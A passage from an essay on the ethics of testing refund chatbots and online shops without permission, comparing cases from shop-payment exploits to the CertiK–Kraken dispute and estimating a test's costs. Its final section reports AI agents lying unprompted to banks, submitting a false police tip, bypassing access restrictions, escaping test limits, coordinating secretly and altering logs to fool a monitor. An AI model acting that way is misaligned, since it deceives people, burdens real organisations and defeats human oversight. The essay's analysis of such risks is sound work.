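The transcript proves that the chatbot made the promise, but not that the company's systems would have honoured it. When a small British shop's chatbot produced a code for 80% off, the checkout rejected it. A tester who had published without trying the code would have reported a much worse flaw than the shop had.

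Some researchers stop even earlier, before buying anything. Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, tested whether Amazon steers people who look at vaccine misinformation towards more of it. They used bots to run accounts for seven days, with each account repeating a particular action, such as searching for a product or clicking on one. Buying a product is a stronger signal of interest, and the researchers could have bought products and returned them. They decided that this "can be deemed unethical" because it might harm retailers, so the accounts went no further than adding products to their carts.

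The accounts marked existing positive reviews of misleading products as helpful instead of writing fake ones. Their votes didn't change the public count because the accounts had never bought anything.

This restraint limited what the study could show. Accounts that only clicked on misleading products ended up with more misinformation on their homepages than accounts that also added those products to the cart. Juneja and Mitra suggest that Amazon recommends products more aggressively before a customer shows any intention to buy. That may be right, but the accounts never bought anything, so the study didn't test how a purchase affects recommendations. Still, its main findings didn't depend on purchases. For example, 10.47% of the search results collected without accounts promoted misinformation.

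Customers often buy things and return them, so objecting to the return of a single book seems a little fussy. The objection is much stronger for a group of bots set up to return everything they buy, because the retailer offers returns to people who might want the goods.

### Having the benefit cancelled

A tester who lets the company issue the benefit gets evidence from the company's own systems, such as a confirmed order, a refund reference or a gift card with a balance. The tester then has the company cancel the benefit before anyone redeems it.

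In *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), Wang, Chen and colleagues did this with some of their orders. They studied web shops that take payment through an outside cashier, such as PayPal, Amazon Payments or Google Checkout. The shop and the cashier each receive only part of the information about a purchase, and the team found flaws that let a customer pay too little or nothing.

The researchers began with shops installed on their own server, then opened a trial shop on the hosting platform BigCommerce. Every attack worked on both. They still didn't know whether a real shop's fraud checks or bookkeeping would catch a strange order, so they moved on to live stores. A lawyer at Indiana University guided the study, and one of the team's rules was that no store should lose money.

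At JR.com, the website of a New York electronics retailer, the researchers placed several orders at less than the real price. All the orders reached the point of awaiting shipment, and the researchers then cancelled them, as the store's policy allowed.

This left open whether somebody would have stopped the orders before they shipped. So the team ordered one more item, a DVD, at a price higher than the real one, and let the store send it, and it arrived. This may be the cleverest step in the study, because paying too much showed that customers could set their own price about as well as paying too little did, and the store made a small profit.

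A refund tester could occasionally use the same idea, for example by testing whether a chatbot will agree to charge more than the list price. This won't always work, because a fraud check may look only for underpayments, and there is more reason for a chatbot to refuse a discount than an overpayment.

Cancellation can fail for ordinary reasons. Support staff may not understand why a customer wants a voucher cancelled, or a stranger may see the code in a screenshot and use it first. A card refund may already have gone through by the time someone at the shop reads the tester's email, in which case the tester has to pay the money back instead.

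### Redeeming the benefit and repaying it

Restitution means returning the goods or the money, or paying the difference. Wang and colleagues did this at several other stores. They bought a DVD from GoodEmotionsDVD.com for less than its price and later paid the difference. At *Linux Journal*'s online store, they paid $5.99 for one digital issue and downloaded two. A download cannot be returned, so the only useful restitution in such a case is to pay for it.

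The team placed at least eight orders on live stores, and only one store noticed anything wrong. The team could not have learned how rarely stores notice from its own test shops. A few hours after the order, LuxePurses.com wrote that the customer had paid only $17.41 of the $27.15 due. The team paid the missing $9.74, and the store thanked them. The order was only number 175, and the researchers suspected that someone had spotted the problem by chance.

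At Buy.com, the team received an alcohol tester and a charger for free, then tried to pay $5.99 for the alcohol tester. They explained the problem to customer service and offered a credit card, but got a generic reply about delayed billing. They wrote again to say that they were security researchers who had not paid and would like to. Buy.com replied that its records showed it had billed them $5.99 on June 10, 2010.

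It is surprisingly hard to pay a shop for an order it has already recorded as paid. The researchers eventually returned both items, but they waited until the 45-day refund period was over because Buy.com might otherwise have refunded money it had never received.

Accounts of the study have simplified how the researchers handled what they obtained. Indiana University's announcement, *Amazon, others make fixes after IU informaticists uncover online security flaws* (2011), stated that the researchers "returned any property received", although they had paid for some of it instead. The Register's *Exploit-wielding boffins go on free online shopping binge* used the word "defraud" and described the returns as a way around legal and ethical constraints. The stores were mostly grateful, but none had agreed to the test beforehand, and the lawyer who advised the researchers could not consent on the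 stores' behalf.

### A $16.70 lunch

In a May 2015 post on the Sakurity blog, security researcher Egor Homakov described testing Starbucks gift cards. He bought three cards for $5 each. The company's website let customers move money between cards, and a flaw sometimes duplicated the money they transferred. After a few failed attempts, he had $20 on cards that had cost him $15.

Homakov could have reported the flaw then, but he thought Starbucks might deny it or blame a caching problem, meaning that the website had displayed an out-of-date balance. So he went to a nearby Starbucks and spent $16.70.

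He had paid for the first $15, so he had to spend more than that to prove that the extra credit was real. He went over by $1.70, about as little as the price of a sandwich allowed. He then added $10 to the cards from his credit card, joking that this was to make sure nobody would jail him over $1.70.

BBC News' *Starbucks says gift card hack was 'fraudulent activity'* described the top-up as repaying the $1.70. Topping up a gift card is closer to making a deposit than to paying a debt, so this is true only if he left enough money on the cards. He had now paid $25 and consumed $16.70, so he should have had $8.30 left. Unless Starbucks had corrected the balance, however, the cards held $13.30 ($20 − $16.70 + $10), including the duplicated $5. He could have fixed this by asking Starbucks to remove $5.

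When he tried to report the flaw, customer support couldn't connect him with anyone technical, and an email he sent on March 23 got no answer until April 29. By pestering others, he still got the flaw fixed in about ten days. Someone from Starbucks then phoned him and, by his account, talked about "fraud" and "malicious actions" instead of thanking him. The company used similar language with BBC News. Graham Cluley, a security expert, told the BBC he understood why Starbucks was annoyed but said it should have been grateful.

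Both reactions are understandable. Homakov had spent $1.70 of the company's money without asking. He had also saved it from someone who might have spent a great deal more, a point he made himself by estimating how many millions he could have earned from selling the credit. (This may not have been the most soothing way to put it.)

### Nearly $3 million from Kraken

In June 2024 CertiK, a company that checks the security of blockchain software, found that the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken credited customers with deposits that hadn't gone through. According to The Block's *Kraken discloses it was exploited for nearly $3 million*, Kraken's chief security officer, Nick Percoco, said the researcher who found the flaw had first credited an account with $4. Percoco thought this was enough to prove the flaw and claim a sizable reward.

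CertiK went much further. SC Media's *CertiK researchers accused of stealing $3M before reporting crypto bug* gives the company's timeline. On June 5, CertiK made a test deposit worth about $116. Two days later, it withdrew about $52,400. It continued making large deposits and withdrawals until June 9, when it reported the flaw. By then, it had deposited more than $4.3 million and withdrawn nearly $3 million.

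CertiK argued that the large withdrawals were part of the test, because it wanted to see whether they would set off Kraken's alarms. They didn't, and a $4 test could not have shown that. But testing the alarms requires the company's agreement, and Kraken could have arranged such a test without telling its staff, as shops do with mystery shoppers.

CertiK also pointed out that the coins had been "minted out of thin air" (Solimano, *Certik Returns $3 Million To Kraken Amid Controversy For Holding Funds ‘Hostage’*). That describes the account balance, which Kraken's software had issued by mistake, but the funds CertiK withdrew came from Kraken's own reserves. Similarly, a chatbot can create a flight voucher from nothing, but anyone who redeems it takes a real seat from the airline.

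Kraken and CertiK then argued about repayment. Percoco accused the researchers of refusing to return anything until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have done, and called this extortion. CertiK replied that Kraken had threatened its employees, demanded repayment of the wrong amount within six hours, and given no address to send it to.

Kraken asked for about $2.84 million and CertiK returned about $2.7 million, by the dollar values in Solimano's article. The mix of coins differed more than the total. Kraken requested $907,000 in USDT, a coin that tracks the dollar, but received $29,000 in USDT and much more ether than it had requested. DL News reported that CertiK had exchanged USDT for ether and had sent some of the money through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from and was then under US sanctions. Taylor Monahan, a security expert, commented that a well-meaning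 hacker does not do this. A tester who holds somebody else's money should not exchange it or move it except to return it, whatever CertiK's reasons were for doing so.

Percoco confirmed the next day that Kraken had its money back, minus a small amount in fees. According to CoinDesk's *Kraken Says Hackers Turned to 'Extortion' After Exploiting Bug for $3M* (2024), Kraken refused to pay a bounty because its rules required testers to take only the minimum and return it, and it was already working with law enforcement. In a post reproduced in Coinlive's *CertiK responded to the recent dispute with Kraken on the X platform*, CertiK denied taking part in the bounty programme or asking for a reward. If it did not take part, it lacked any permission the programme would have given. CertiK later admitted "errors in judgment" and poor communication.

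### Keeping the benefit

Once a tester has received a refund, they have shown that the shop pays, and keeping the money usually proves nothing more. A tester who also wants to know what the company does afterwards, such as whether it ever notices the mistake or takes the money back, has to wait before returning it. They still don't have to spend the money in the meantime or keep it when the test is over.

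Many payment cards give customers a small percentage of each purchase as cashback. In *Refunded but Rewarded*, Rashid and Rath (2026) investigated what happens to the cashback when the customer returns the goods. They used their existing accounts with six American card issuers, which they do not name, and kept each purchase under $50. Typically they bought something, redeemed the cashback, returned the goods for a refund, and watched the account.

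Issuer A, which paid 5% on some purchases, never reclaimed cashback on returned goods. Issuer B paid cashback at the end of each billing period and ignored returns made in the next one. Issuers C, D and E deducted it, even if that pushed the customer's reward balance below zero, and then withheld new rewards until the customer had made up the difference. Issuer F did the same, but only at the end of the billing period. Someone who redeemed the cashback, returned the goods and then stopped using the card could keep the money indefinitely.

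Testing C, D, E and F required redemption, because the researchers could see whether a balance would go below zero only after spending it. These issuers also collected repayment themselves, though F could do so only if the researchers kept using the card.

The test of Issuer A may not have needed the researchers to redeem the cashback. If they had left it in the account, they could still have seen that the refund didn't reduce it. By redeeming it and moving it to another account, they showed that a customer could put the money out of the issuer's reach, which hardly needed demonstrating.

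Rashid and Rath write that they designed the experiments to confirm how the systems behave, not to make money, but they never mention giving back the cashback from Issuers A and B. The sums were tiny (at 5%, Issuer A would have paid less than $2.50 on each purchase), and they may have returned the money without thinking it worth reporting. But their whole argument is that a customer has no right to cashback on a purchase they have undone, so they ought to account for their own cashback in the paper.

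Their reporting record is more complete. They reported the flaw to Issuer A through its private bug bounty programme on October 25, 2025. The issuer acknowledged the report three days later, and in January 2026 it confirmed the flaw as one it already knew about. They could find no way to report the problem to Issuer B. They phoned customer support on April 1, 2026, without success, and later emailed two likely addresses but got no answer. They didn't report Issuer F's delay, because they saw it as a design trade-off, not a clear vulnerability.

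The study also depended on buying and returning goods, which Juneja and Mitra had avoided. The merchants' work in processing those returns helped expose a flaw in another company's reward system.

Giving an awkward refund to charity is kinder than the tester spending it on themselves, but the tester is still deciding what to do with the shop's money. The shop may prefer to choose its own charity or use the money for expenses such as rent.

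### The five cases compared

| Case | Value | Furthest stage | Permission | Restitution | Company's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Mitra, Amazon | Nothing taken | Products in a cart | None described | None needed | None described |
| Wang and colleagues, several web stores | A few dollars per order | Redeemed at some stores, cancelled at JR.com | None from the stores; a university lawyer advised | Cancellations, returns and payments | Mostly thanks; Buy.com thought they had paid |
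| Homakov, Starbucks | $5 duplicated, $1.70 of it spent | Redeemed | None | $10 added to the cards | Fixed the flaw and called the test fraudulent |
| CertiK, Kraken | Nearly $3 million | Redeemed | A bounty programme that CertiK says it didn't join | Returned after a dispute, minus fees | Alleged extortion, refused a bounty, contacted law enforcement |
| Rashid and Rath, six card issuers | Cashback on purchases under $50 | Redeemed; unclear whether kept at A and B | Own accounts; private bounty programme at A | Deductions by C, D, E and F; none mentioned at A and B | A confirmed the flaw; B didn't reply |

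Five cases are too few to show what makes a company angry. The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation, because Starbucks complained about $1.70, while the store that noticed Wang's team had underpaid by $9.74 sent a friendly email. The team's offer to pay before anyone accused them may have helped.

Quick and complete repayment can matter even when someone clearly did wrong. White's *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* describes an attacker who drained about $3.8 million from a cryptocurrency service. The service published addresses for returning the money and warned that it had identified the attacker, who sent everything back the next day with a message admitting fault. The service then stopped its investigation, but it had no obligation to do so, since repayment doesn't undo a taking, as the fraud cases show.

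### "It was only a display error"

Homakov's worry was reasonable. A company that sees a screenshot of a $100 credit can reply that the number was a glitch, the credit had no value, and its real controls would have stopped anyone from spending it. Sometimes that's true, as with the 80% discount code. The tester could settle the matter by spending the credit, but would then have taken something. The question is what other evidence would be enough.

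A tester can usually find out whether a discount code works without placing an order, by putting an item in the cart, entering the code and seeing whether the total falls. For a gift card or store credit, the tester can save the balance page, the confirmation email and any reference number, then check the balance again a few days later, when a caching problem would probably have cleared up.

Confirmation from the company is even better evidence that the credit was real. The tester can send the reference number and ask whether the credit is valid and how much it is worth. Asking to cancel the credit may work just as well, because a company that says it has cancelled a $100 credit has more or less admitted that the credit existed.

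Confirmation isn't foolproof, though. Buy.com confirmed in writing that the researchers had paid, and it was wrong, because the flaw had corrupted the very records that its staff consulted. In a case like that, the tester needs records from two companies that ought to agree. If the shop's records show a payment of $5.99 and the payment service's records show none, the mismatch proves the flaw without anybody having to open a parcel. (It wouldn't prove that the shop would send the parcel, which was the other thing Wang's team wanted to know.)

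Homakov could have sent Starbucks his receipts for $15 and pictures of cards worth $20, promised not to use the cards, and asked for the true balance in writing. He might have waited weeks, given how long the company took to answer his email, but the wait would have done him little harm, and Starbucks would have had much less reason to call him a fraudster. If it had then insisted that the extra $5 didn't exist, he could have asked permission to try buying a sandwich with it.

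The tester can also publish the smaller claim, "The chatbot issued a $100 credit, which we did not spend," which is already useful. If the company insists that the credit was worthless, the tester can print that too and let readers judge whether that is reassuring.

A few claims can still be tested only by redeeming the benefit, mainly claims about what happens after the company issues it, such as whether a warehouse ships an unpaid order or whether a card issuer takes back cashback that the customer has already spent. Even then, if the company hasn't consented, the tester should redeem the smallest amount that answers the question and work out beforehand how to repay it. Wang and colleagues might have had less trouble with Buy.com if they had known in advance whom to pay.

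### Agreements about returning the money

The cryptocurrency industry has often had to recover money from hackers, and it has written some of what it learned into contracts. The best-known contract comes from the Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit. Its *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* traces the idea to an attack on a service called Nomad. Attackers drained more than $190 million over several hours, while "white hats", or well-intentioned hackers, held back because they had no legal protection.

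Under the agreement, a crypto service promises in advance not to take legal action against someone who rescues its money during an attack. The rescuer takes the money before the thief can, sends it to an address the service has published, and receives a reward at a preset rate.

The deadline for returning the money varies between documents. The Security Alliance's page and a proposal for the trading service 1inch give rescuers 72 hours. MacWha's guide for rescuers, *Safe Harbor for Whitehats*, gives them six hours, or 48 if they have told the service why they need longer. A version of the contract with edits up to September 2023, *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials*, requires them to notify the service if they can't return the money within six hours. Each service can adjust the terms, so rescuers have to check which ones apply.

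The reward is normally 10% of what the rescuer returns, up to a limit. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* recommends a limit of $1 million, and Lido, another crypto service, set one of $2 million. *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, by Orest, Ilya and Dickson, proposed $500,000 for 1inch. Under the 1inch proposal, someone who rescued $3 million would earn $300,000, and someone who rescued $10 million would earn $500,000 instead of $1 million.

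The 1inch proposal limits a rescuer's reward to the maximum the company pays for a flaw reported through its bug bounty. If the limit were higher, a hacker who discovered a flaw might earn more by waiting for an attack than by reporting it. The 2023 contract lets a service decide whether rescuers may deduct the reward before returning the money. The 1inch proposal prohibits this deduction, partly because the money often belongs to the service's users.

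The agreement wouldn't have protected CertiK, because it covers only attacks that somebody else has started, and CertiK made the withdrawals itself. Orest and colleagues add that a person who caused an attack doesn't become eligible by giving the money back. A refund tester would also be ineligible, because the shop was in no danger before the test. The agreement is also only a civil contract, so it can't stop a prosecution.

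A shop could publish an address for reporting unwanted refunds, explain how to return them, set a deadline of, say, 72 hours, and state what it pays for a useful report. Kraken and CertiK argued about the amount, the deadline and the address, all of which they could have settled beforehand.

In September 2026, with no reward agreed beforehand, hackers withdrew 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid Network, a service run by Blockstream. According to *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026), they said they were white hats and asked whether "sending most back" would be acceptable. After hours of public negotiation with Blockstream, they returned most of the bitcoin and kept 598.5, worth about $47 million, as a reward.

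That is 15% of what they took. The Security Alliance's recommended terms would have capped even a genuine rescuer's reward at $1 million. People who choose their own reward while holding the rest of the money are keeping part of the benefit.

### Bounties, papers and publicity

A tester who returns all the money may still gain from the test by collecting a bounty, publishing a paper, or becoming briefly famous. A company could fairly ask why these gains are acceptable when keeping a $100 refund is not.

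A tester who expects a $500 bounty shouldn't keep the $100 refund as an advance, because the company chooses to pay bounties but never chose to give away the refund. The tester should return it first and get paid separately, as 1inch proposes for its rescuers.

A bounty stops being voluntary if the tester is holding something the company wants back, which is why Kraken's accusation was so serious. Percoco claimed that the researchers had also demanded a call with a business development team. CertiK maintained that Kraken was the first to mention a bounty, but this defence would have been much stronger if CertiK had not been holding nearly $3 million of Kraken's money at the time.

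Publication is different because the reward comes from readers, employers and other researchers. Wang and colleagues got a conference paper, an acknowledgement from Amazon and some press coverage, none of it from Buy.com. The public also learned something about the shops it uses. If earning a reputation by exposing a company's mistakes counted as taking from the company, reporters and safety inspectors would be doing the same.

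The prospect of publicity can still affect how far a tester goes. Wang's paper includes photographs of the goods that arrived, and a box with a charger in it is more interesting to look at than a table of mismatched payments. BBC News might not have covered Homakov's discovery if it had involved only a wrong number on a web page and not a free lunch. A tester who is about to redeem something should therefore ask whether the company needs more proof or whether redeeming it would only make a better story.

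## Losses that remain when nothing is claimed

A tester who turns down every refund still uses the company's computers and may take up its employees' time. These losses are usually small, but in a test without permission, the company never agreed to them and doesn't know the reason for them.

### Where the costs come from

Every chatbot reply costs money to compute, and an employee's time costs more. If the chatbot hands an invented complaint about a broken parcel over to an employee, that person has to read the conversation, look up the order and perhaps ask the warehouse about the parcel. The shop may not pay any extra wages, because the employee is already on shift, but other customers then wait longer.

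Some tests also require placing an order, and the shop may reserve its last pair of headphones until the tester cancels. Tannenbaum had to allow for a similar problem when comparing sales agents on 100 websites, because a hotel room booked by one visitor was no longer available to the others. A hotel can probably resell a room that is cancelled weeks before the stay, but if the tester cancels on the day, the hotel may lose a night's income even though it gave nothing away.

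Automatic credits can cost a shop money later. The shop may add $20 to the tester's account and apply it to the next order without asking. A tester who buys a cable there the following month may spend the credit without noticing.

The shop may also flag the tester's account for fraud, which is reasonable. The tester can accept that, but the flag might also cover an address or payment card that other people use. If the shop's fraud system learns from past claims, ten polite, invented complaints about late parcels could make it slightly more likely to flag similar complaints from real customers.

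Invented complaints also distort the figures a company uses to make decisions. A large retailer would hardly notice a dozen false reports of broken headphones, but a small shop might change its courier or drop a good supplier because of them. Tannenbaum removed visitors who behaved like bots, for example by never scrolling, but a person testing by hand would have passed that filter. That person might even have paused the agent for everyone else on the site by obtaining one unauthorised discount.

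Finally, an employee who approved a refund for a false complaint may have to explain it to a manager, and a bad rating from a tester may count against them. The employers in Tannenbaum's trial didn't receive individual performance data on their sales staff. A tester working without permission can't offer that protection, because the shop has the transcripts and can use them as it likes.

### What 500 conversations cost

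Some of these costs are easy to estimate. The expected cost of a test to the company is

**C = n × (c + p × s + q × v)**

where *n* is the number of conversations and *c* is the computing cost of each one. A share *p* of the conversations reaches an employee, at a cost of *s* each time, and a share *q* leaves behind a credit of value *v* that nobody can cancel.

According to Tannenbaum's figures, a conversation with the agent running on GPT-5.2 cost $0.14, and one with a human employee cost $3.40. The other values are assumptions: 500 conversations, of which 3% reach an employee and 0.4% leave a $20 credit.

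| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 500 × $0.14 | $70 |
| Employees' time | 15 × $3.40 | $51 |
| Credits that nobody can cancel | 2 × $20 | $40 |
| **All three** | | **$161** |

The $3.40 figure is probably too low for a refund test. It comes from sales chats, and an employee investigating a suspicious claim may need much longer than one recommending a sofa. The estimate also depends heavily on how often the chatbot transfers a conversation to an employee. If it transferred 20% of them, employee time would cost $340 and the whole test $450. The formula leaves out held stock, fraud flags, distorted data and blame, which are hard to price from outside the company.

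A loss of $161 is much worse for some companies than for others. Suppose a small shop and a large chain both keep five cents of profit from each dollar of sales, so each has to sell $3,220 worth of goods to make up the loss. That takes just over three days for a shop that sells $1,000 worth a day, and about 28 seconds for a chain that sells $10 million worth a day.

### A letter to 240 restaurants

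Two well-known field experiments took nothing from the businesses they studied and still did a good deal of harm.

In August 2001 Francis Flynn, an assistant professor at Columbia Business School, wrote to 240 New York restaurants to see how they would respond to a complaint. Just Food's *University professor gets more than he bargained for* reports that he used official Columbia stationery and claimed to have fallen violently ill after an anniversary dinner with his wife. He didn't ask for a refund, and he wrote that he did not intend to contact regulators and was telling the owner only "in anticipation that you will respond accordingly".

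According to Times Higher Education, Flynn hadn't mentioned what he ate or when, so the staff searched through reservations, orders and suppliers for a dinner that had never taken place. Mondaq's *Subjects of Professor's "Ill-Conceived" Research Project Can Pursue Claims* (2004) quotes one restaurateur testifying that the kitchen destroyed food worth thousands of dollars. The restaurant also told its suppliers to check their stock and warned its staff that anyone responsible would be fired and probably never work in the field again. By the restaurants' account, the city's health department investigated and employees had to provide stool samples. Some of the restaurateurs tried to send flowers to the fictitious address on the letter.

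Flynn apologised and promised not to publish any of the data. The dean sent a hand-delivered apology to all 240 owners. Columbia hadn't known about the study and had no policy on such research, according to Quimbee's *164 Mulberry Street Corp. v. Columbia University*.

Six restaurateurs sued for $100 million. The trial judge dismissed most of the claims but let some continue, including letter recipients' claims that Flynn had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In January 2004 an appeals court dismissed the claims for punitive damages and otherwise left the judge's orders in place (*164 Mulberry St. Corp. v Columbia Univ.*; Tom, 2004). It held that a jury could decide whether Flynn's conduct had been outrageous enough, but it didn't find him or Columbia liable.

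The distress claims depended partly on whether Flynn's letters were a campaign of harassment. He had written to different people, but the court thought the letters might together amount to a campaign because they all came from him. It accepted that he hadn't meant to harass anyone, but said he might have "recklessly disregarded" what the letters could do. This reasoning should worry anyone who plans to test many companies, because a court could treat one complaint sent to each of 240 shops as a single large test, even if the tester thinks of it as a very small test repeated.

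A complaint about a late parcel is much less frightening than a report of food poisoning and unlikely to lead to a similar lawsuit. But a refund tester could easily repeat Flynn's mistake by inventing a more dramatic story than the test needs. If the tester reports that the headphones caught fire, the shop may have to stop selling them and warn everyone who bought a pair. The tester should choose the least alarming complaint that will answer the question.

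### Emails about privacy law

Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, of Princeton University and Radboud University, ran into trouble with a much milder message. In 2021 they were studying how websites respond to people who ask what personal data a company holds about them. People have the right to ask this under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the CCPA, a Californian privacy law. Few websites publish how they handle these requests in detail, so the researchers asked them.

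The study used an automated system to find the right email address for each website. Addresses the system rated as fairly likely to be correct received a message describing the study. Those it rated higher received one or more questions falsely presented as coming from an ordinary user. A company that made its privacy address easy to find was therefore presumably more likely to receive the deceptive version.

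MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the messages asked for an answer within 45 days and left some recipients worried about regulators or lawsuits. Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, saw value in "secret shopper" research but said many businesses would have to pay outside lawyers to help them reply. At $300 an hour, one hour of a lawyer's time would cost nearly twice as much as the 500 chatbot conversations above.

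The researchers said on the study's website that they knew of no adverse consequences for a company that ignored the emails, but this was little help to a recipient who didn't know the study existed.

Princeton's review board had decided that the project wasn't research on human subjects, much as Minnesota's had with the flawed contributions to Linux. The team stopped sending emails on December 15, 2021. Mayer, who led the study, apologised for the burden and accepted responsibility. The team then sent messages advising people to disregard the earlier ones. Mayer at first planned to publish the results anyway, but after more criticism the team deleted all the responses by the end of the month. As with Flynn's letters, many people had gone to some trouble over a study whose data nobody would publish. Mayer did promise to write an ethics case study about what had gone wrong.

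The study may also have harmed people outside it. In *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested that the study might have made it harder for people to exercise their privacy rights. That seems plausible, since a company that has just spent money answering a researcher's invented question may be suspicious of the next real one.

In both experiments, the size of the loss depended mainly on what the recipients believed was at stake. A test that asks for nothing can therefore cause a company a greater loss than one that asks for a $5 refund on a cable. A tester can estimate the loss by imagining what a conscientious employee would do if they believed the message.

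### Who ends up paying

The company that runs a refund system doesn't always bear the losses from it. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a study of customers who use AI to fake evidence of damage, such as a photograph of mould on fresh food. It is based on interviews with 29 people, including 17 who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for the online platforms where merchants sell (one had done both).

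Many Chinese platforms have a "refund only" policy, which lets customers get their money back without returning the goods. A platform may approve a request automatically if the price is low enough and the message contains certain words. If the message suggests that a dispute is escalating, the platform may step in, and it usually sides with the customer. The platform saves on administration, while the merchant loses both the goods and the money and can't opt out.

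A merchant who suspects that a customer's evidence is fake has to prove it. Merchants ask for more evidence, such as a video taken from several angles, but customers often refuse. For cheap goods, the proof can cost more than the product, so the merchant absorbs the loss. Fresh food may be gone before the merchant can inspect it.

These interviews were with people who had dealt with refund fraud, so they can't establish how common it is or how much it costs. They do show that a tester can easily misjudge whose money is at risk. Someone who invents a complaint to see whether a huge platform checks refund claims may be taking $20 from a family that sells fruit. The platform's permission wouldn't solve this if the merchant still had to pay. Before testing any marketplace, the tester should find out whose balance the refund comes from and, if possible, buy from a merchant who has agreed to take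 part.

### When the tester is an AI agent

A person who tests a chatbot by hand eventually gets bored, but an AI agent can send its hundredth message as easily as its first. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) gives an idea of the losses this could cause.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked six agents to recover £350 for a cancelled train. The imaginary passenger had missed the claims deadline by a week. She told the agent to try everything, said she didn't care what it took, and was then unavailable for up to twelve simulated weeks. The agents could read the live web, but Vals AI intercepted every email and web form they sent. A language model wrote the replies, so no real company or official had to deal with the messages.

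The recipients would have had many messages to handle. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. GPT-6 Astra sent 14 to free legal clinics at universities. All six agents asked the passenger's bank to reverse the payment. The bank received 152 messages in total, many of them about identity checks that the agents couldn't complete, and approved none of the requests.

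Grok's messages would have cost their recipients about $636, more than the ticket was worth, if each had taken a real employee as long as one of Tannenbaum's sales chats. On the same assumption, Opus 5.5's eight messages would have cost about $27. There seems to have been only one run per model, so this is weak evidence about which agent is generally the most persistent, but better evidence that the same instruction can lead to very different costs.

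Some of the agents also lied without being asked to. Fable 5.1 found a private email saying that the passenger's mother was ill, told five organisations about the illness, and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash told the bank that the passenger was abroad, and later that she was in a remote area with no phone signal. Even if a tester plans a truthful request, their agent may add a false statement, which is a serious problem if the request is for money.

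Real organisations received messages from an agent in a case Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reports that the model filled out the form there, saying it might have information about a case.

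Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it may not have taken much of a detective's time, but the police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A human tester would presumably have recognised that a murder inquiry was the wrong place to practise filling in forms, but this page was chosen at random, and nobody had considered what a false message might do there.

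Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents besides the tip in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Getting data without paying the fee means taking a benefit, even if nobody at the company wanted the data for free. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

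An agent can also reach a live system when its testers believe it is working on a copy. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and that some of the models got into real systems.

In a more serious case, agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation escaped the limits of their test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Built a Secret Chatroom, Plotted a Hack* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated secretly and hundreds had coordinated the attack. Some had also worked out how to alter their activity records to fool an automated monitor.

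This was far more harmful than asking for a refund, but a refund test could have the same two weaknesses. A limit on each agent isn't enough if there are many agents, since 1,200 agents with a limit of $25 each could cost other people $30,000. A tester who relies on an agent's own record of what it did may also miss a purchase or a refund, so the bank statement and the shop's emails are safer evidence.

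### Setting a loss budget

A loss budget is a limit, set before a test, on the cost the test may impose on others. It should cover the worst plausible result rather than the expected cost, which can be far lower. In the example above, 500 conversations cost the shop $161 on average, but if the chatbot issued a $20 credit every time, the credits alone would cost $10,000.

The easiest way to reduce that figure is to have fewer conversations. If the tester plans ten, each about a $20 order, the worst case is that all ten reach an employee and produce a credit that nobody can cancel, which costs the shop $235.40. If the tester stops at the first credit or the first handover, the test costs at most $24.80 ($1.40 for computing, $3.40 for the employee and $20 for the credit). This works only if the conversations happen one after another, because ten simultaneous conversations might produce ten credits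 before anyone could stop them.

Ten conversations are enough to find a common flaw but not a rare one. If each attempt on a chatbot has a 28% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 96% chance of at least one success. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to less than 10%. Measuring a rare failure takes hundreds of conversations, which should take place in a simulated shop or with the operator's consent.

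Even a $25 budget may be too large for some companies. The small shop above makes $50 of profit a day, so the test could cost it half a day's profit. If the question is about the vendor's software, the tester can look for a bigger company that uses it.

A tester can also block spending at the payment method, for example with a prepaid card that holds only the price of the planned order. An agent told not to buy anything may still try, but the card will decline. However, this won't stop a refund from arriving or an agent from redeeming a voucher that covers the whole price, and some shops may reserve the goods before the payment fails.

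For that reason, a person should approve any step that accepts or redeems something. If the refund tool has no confirmation step, the person has to approve the message requesting the refund before the agent sends it. This is slow, which is another reason to run fewer conversations.

The tester should also write down what will end the test. Besides a credit or a handover, this could be a request to stop, another customer's data appearing in the chat, or any sign that someone has taken the complaint as a safety problem or a legal threat. If an AI agent runs the test, the check for these conditions has to run outside the agent, because an agent set on finishing its task may find a reason to send one more message. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that the incidents in July involved "motivated reasoning". It also describes an outside check that blocks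 a flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The tester should set aside enough money for restitution before the first conversation. For the headphone shop, that means the full $25, including the employee's time. A student or freelancer shouldn't count on reimbursement from a university or newspaper, which may refuse to pay for a test it never approved. The money should stay set aside until the shop confirms that no credits are outstanding, because an automatic credit may appear weeks after the last conversation.

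## Telling the company and publishing the result

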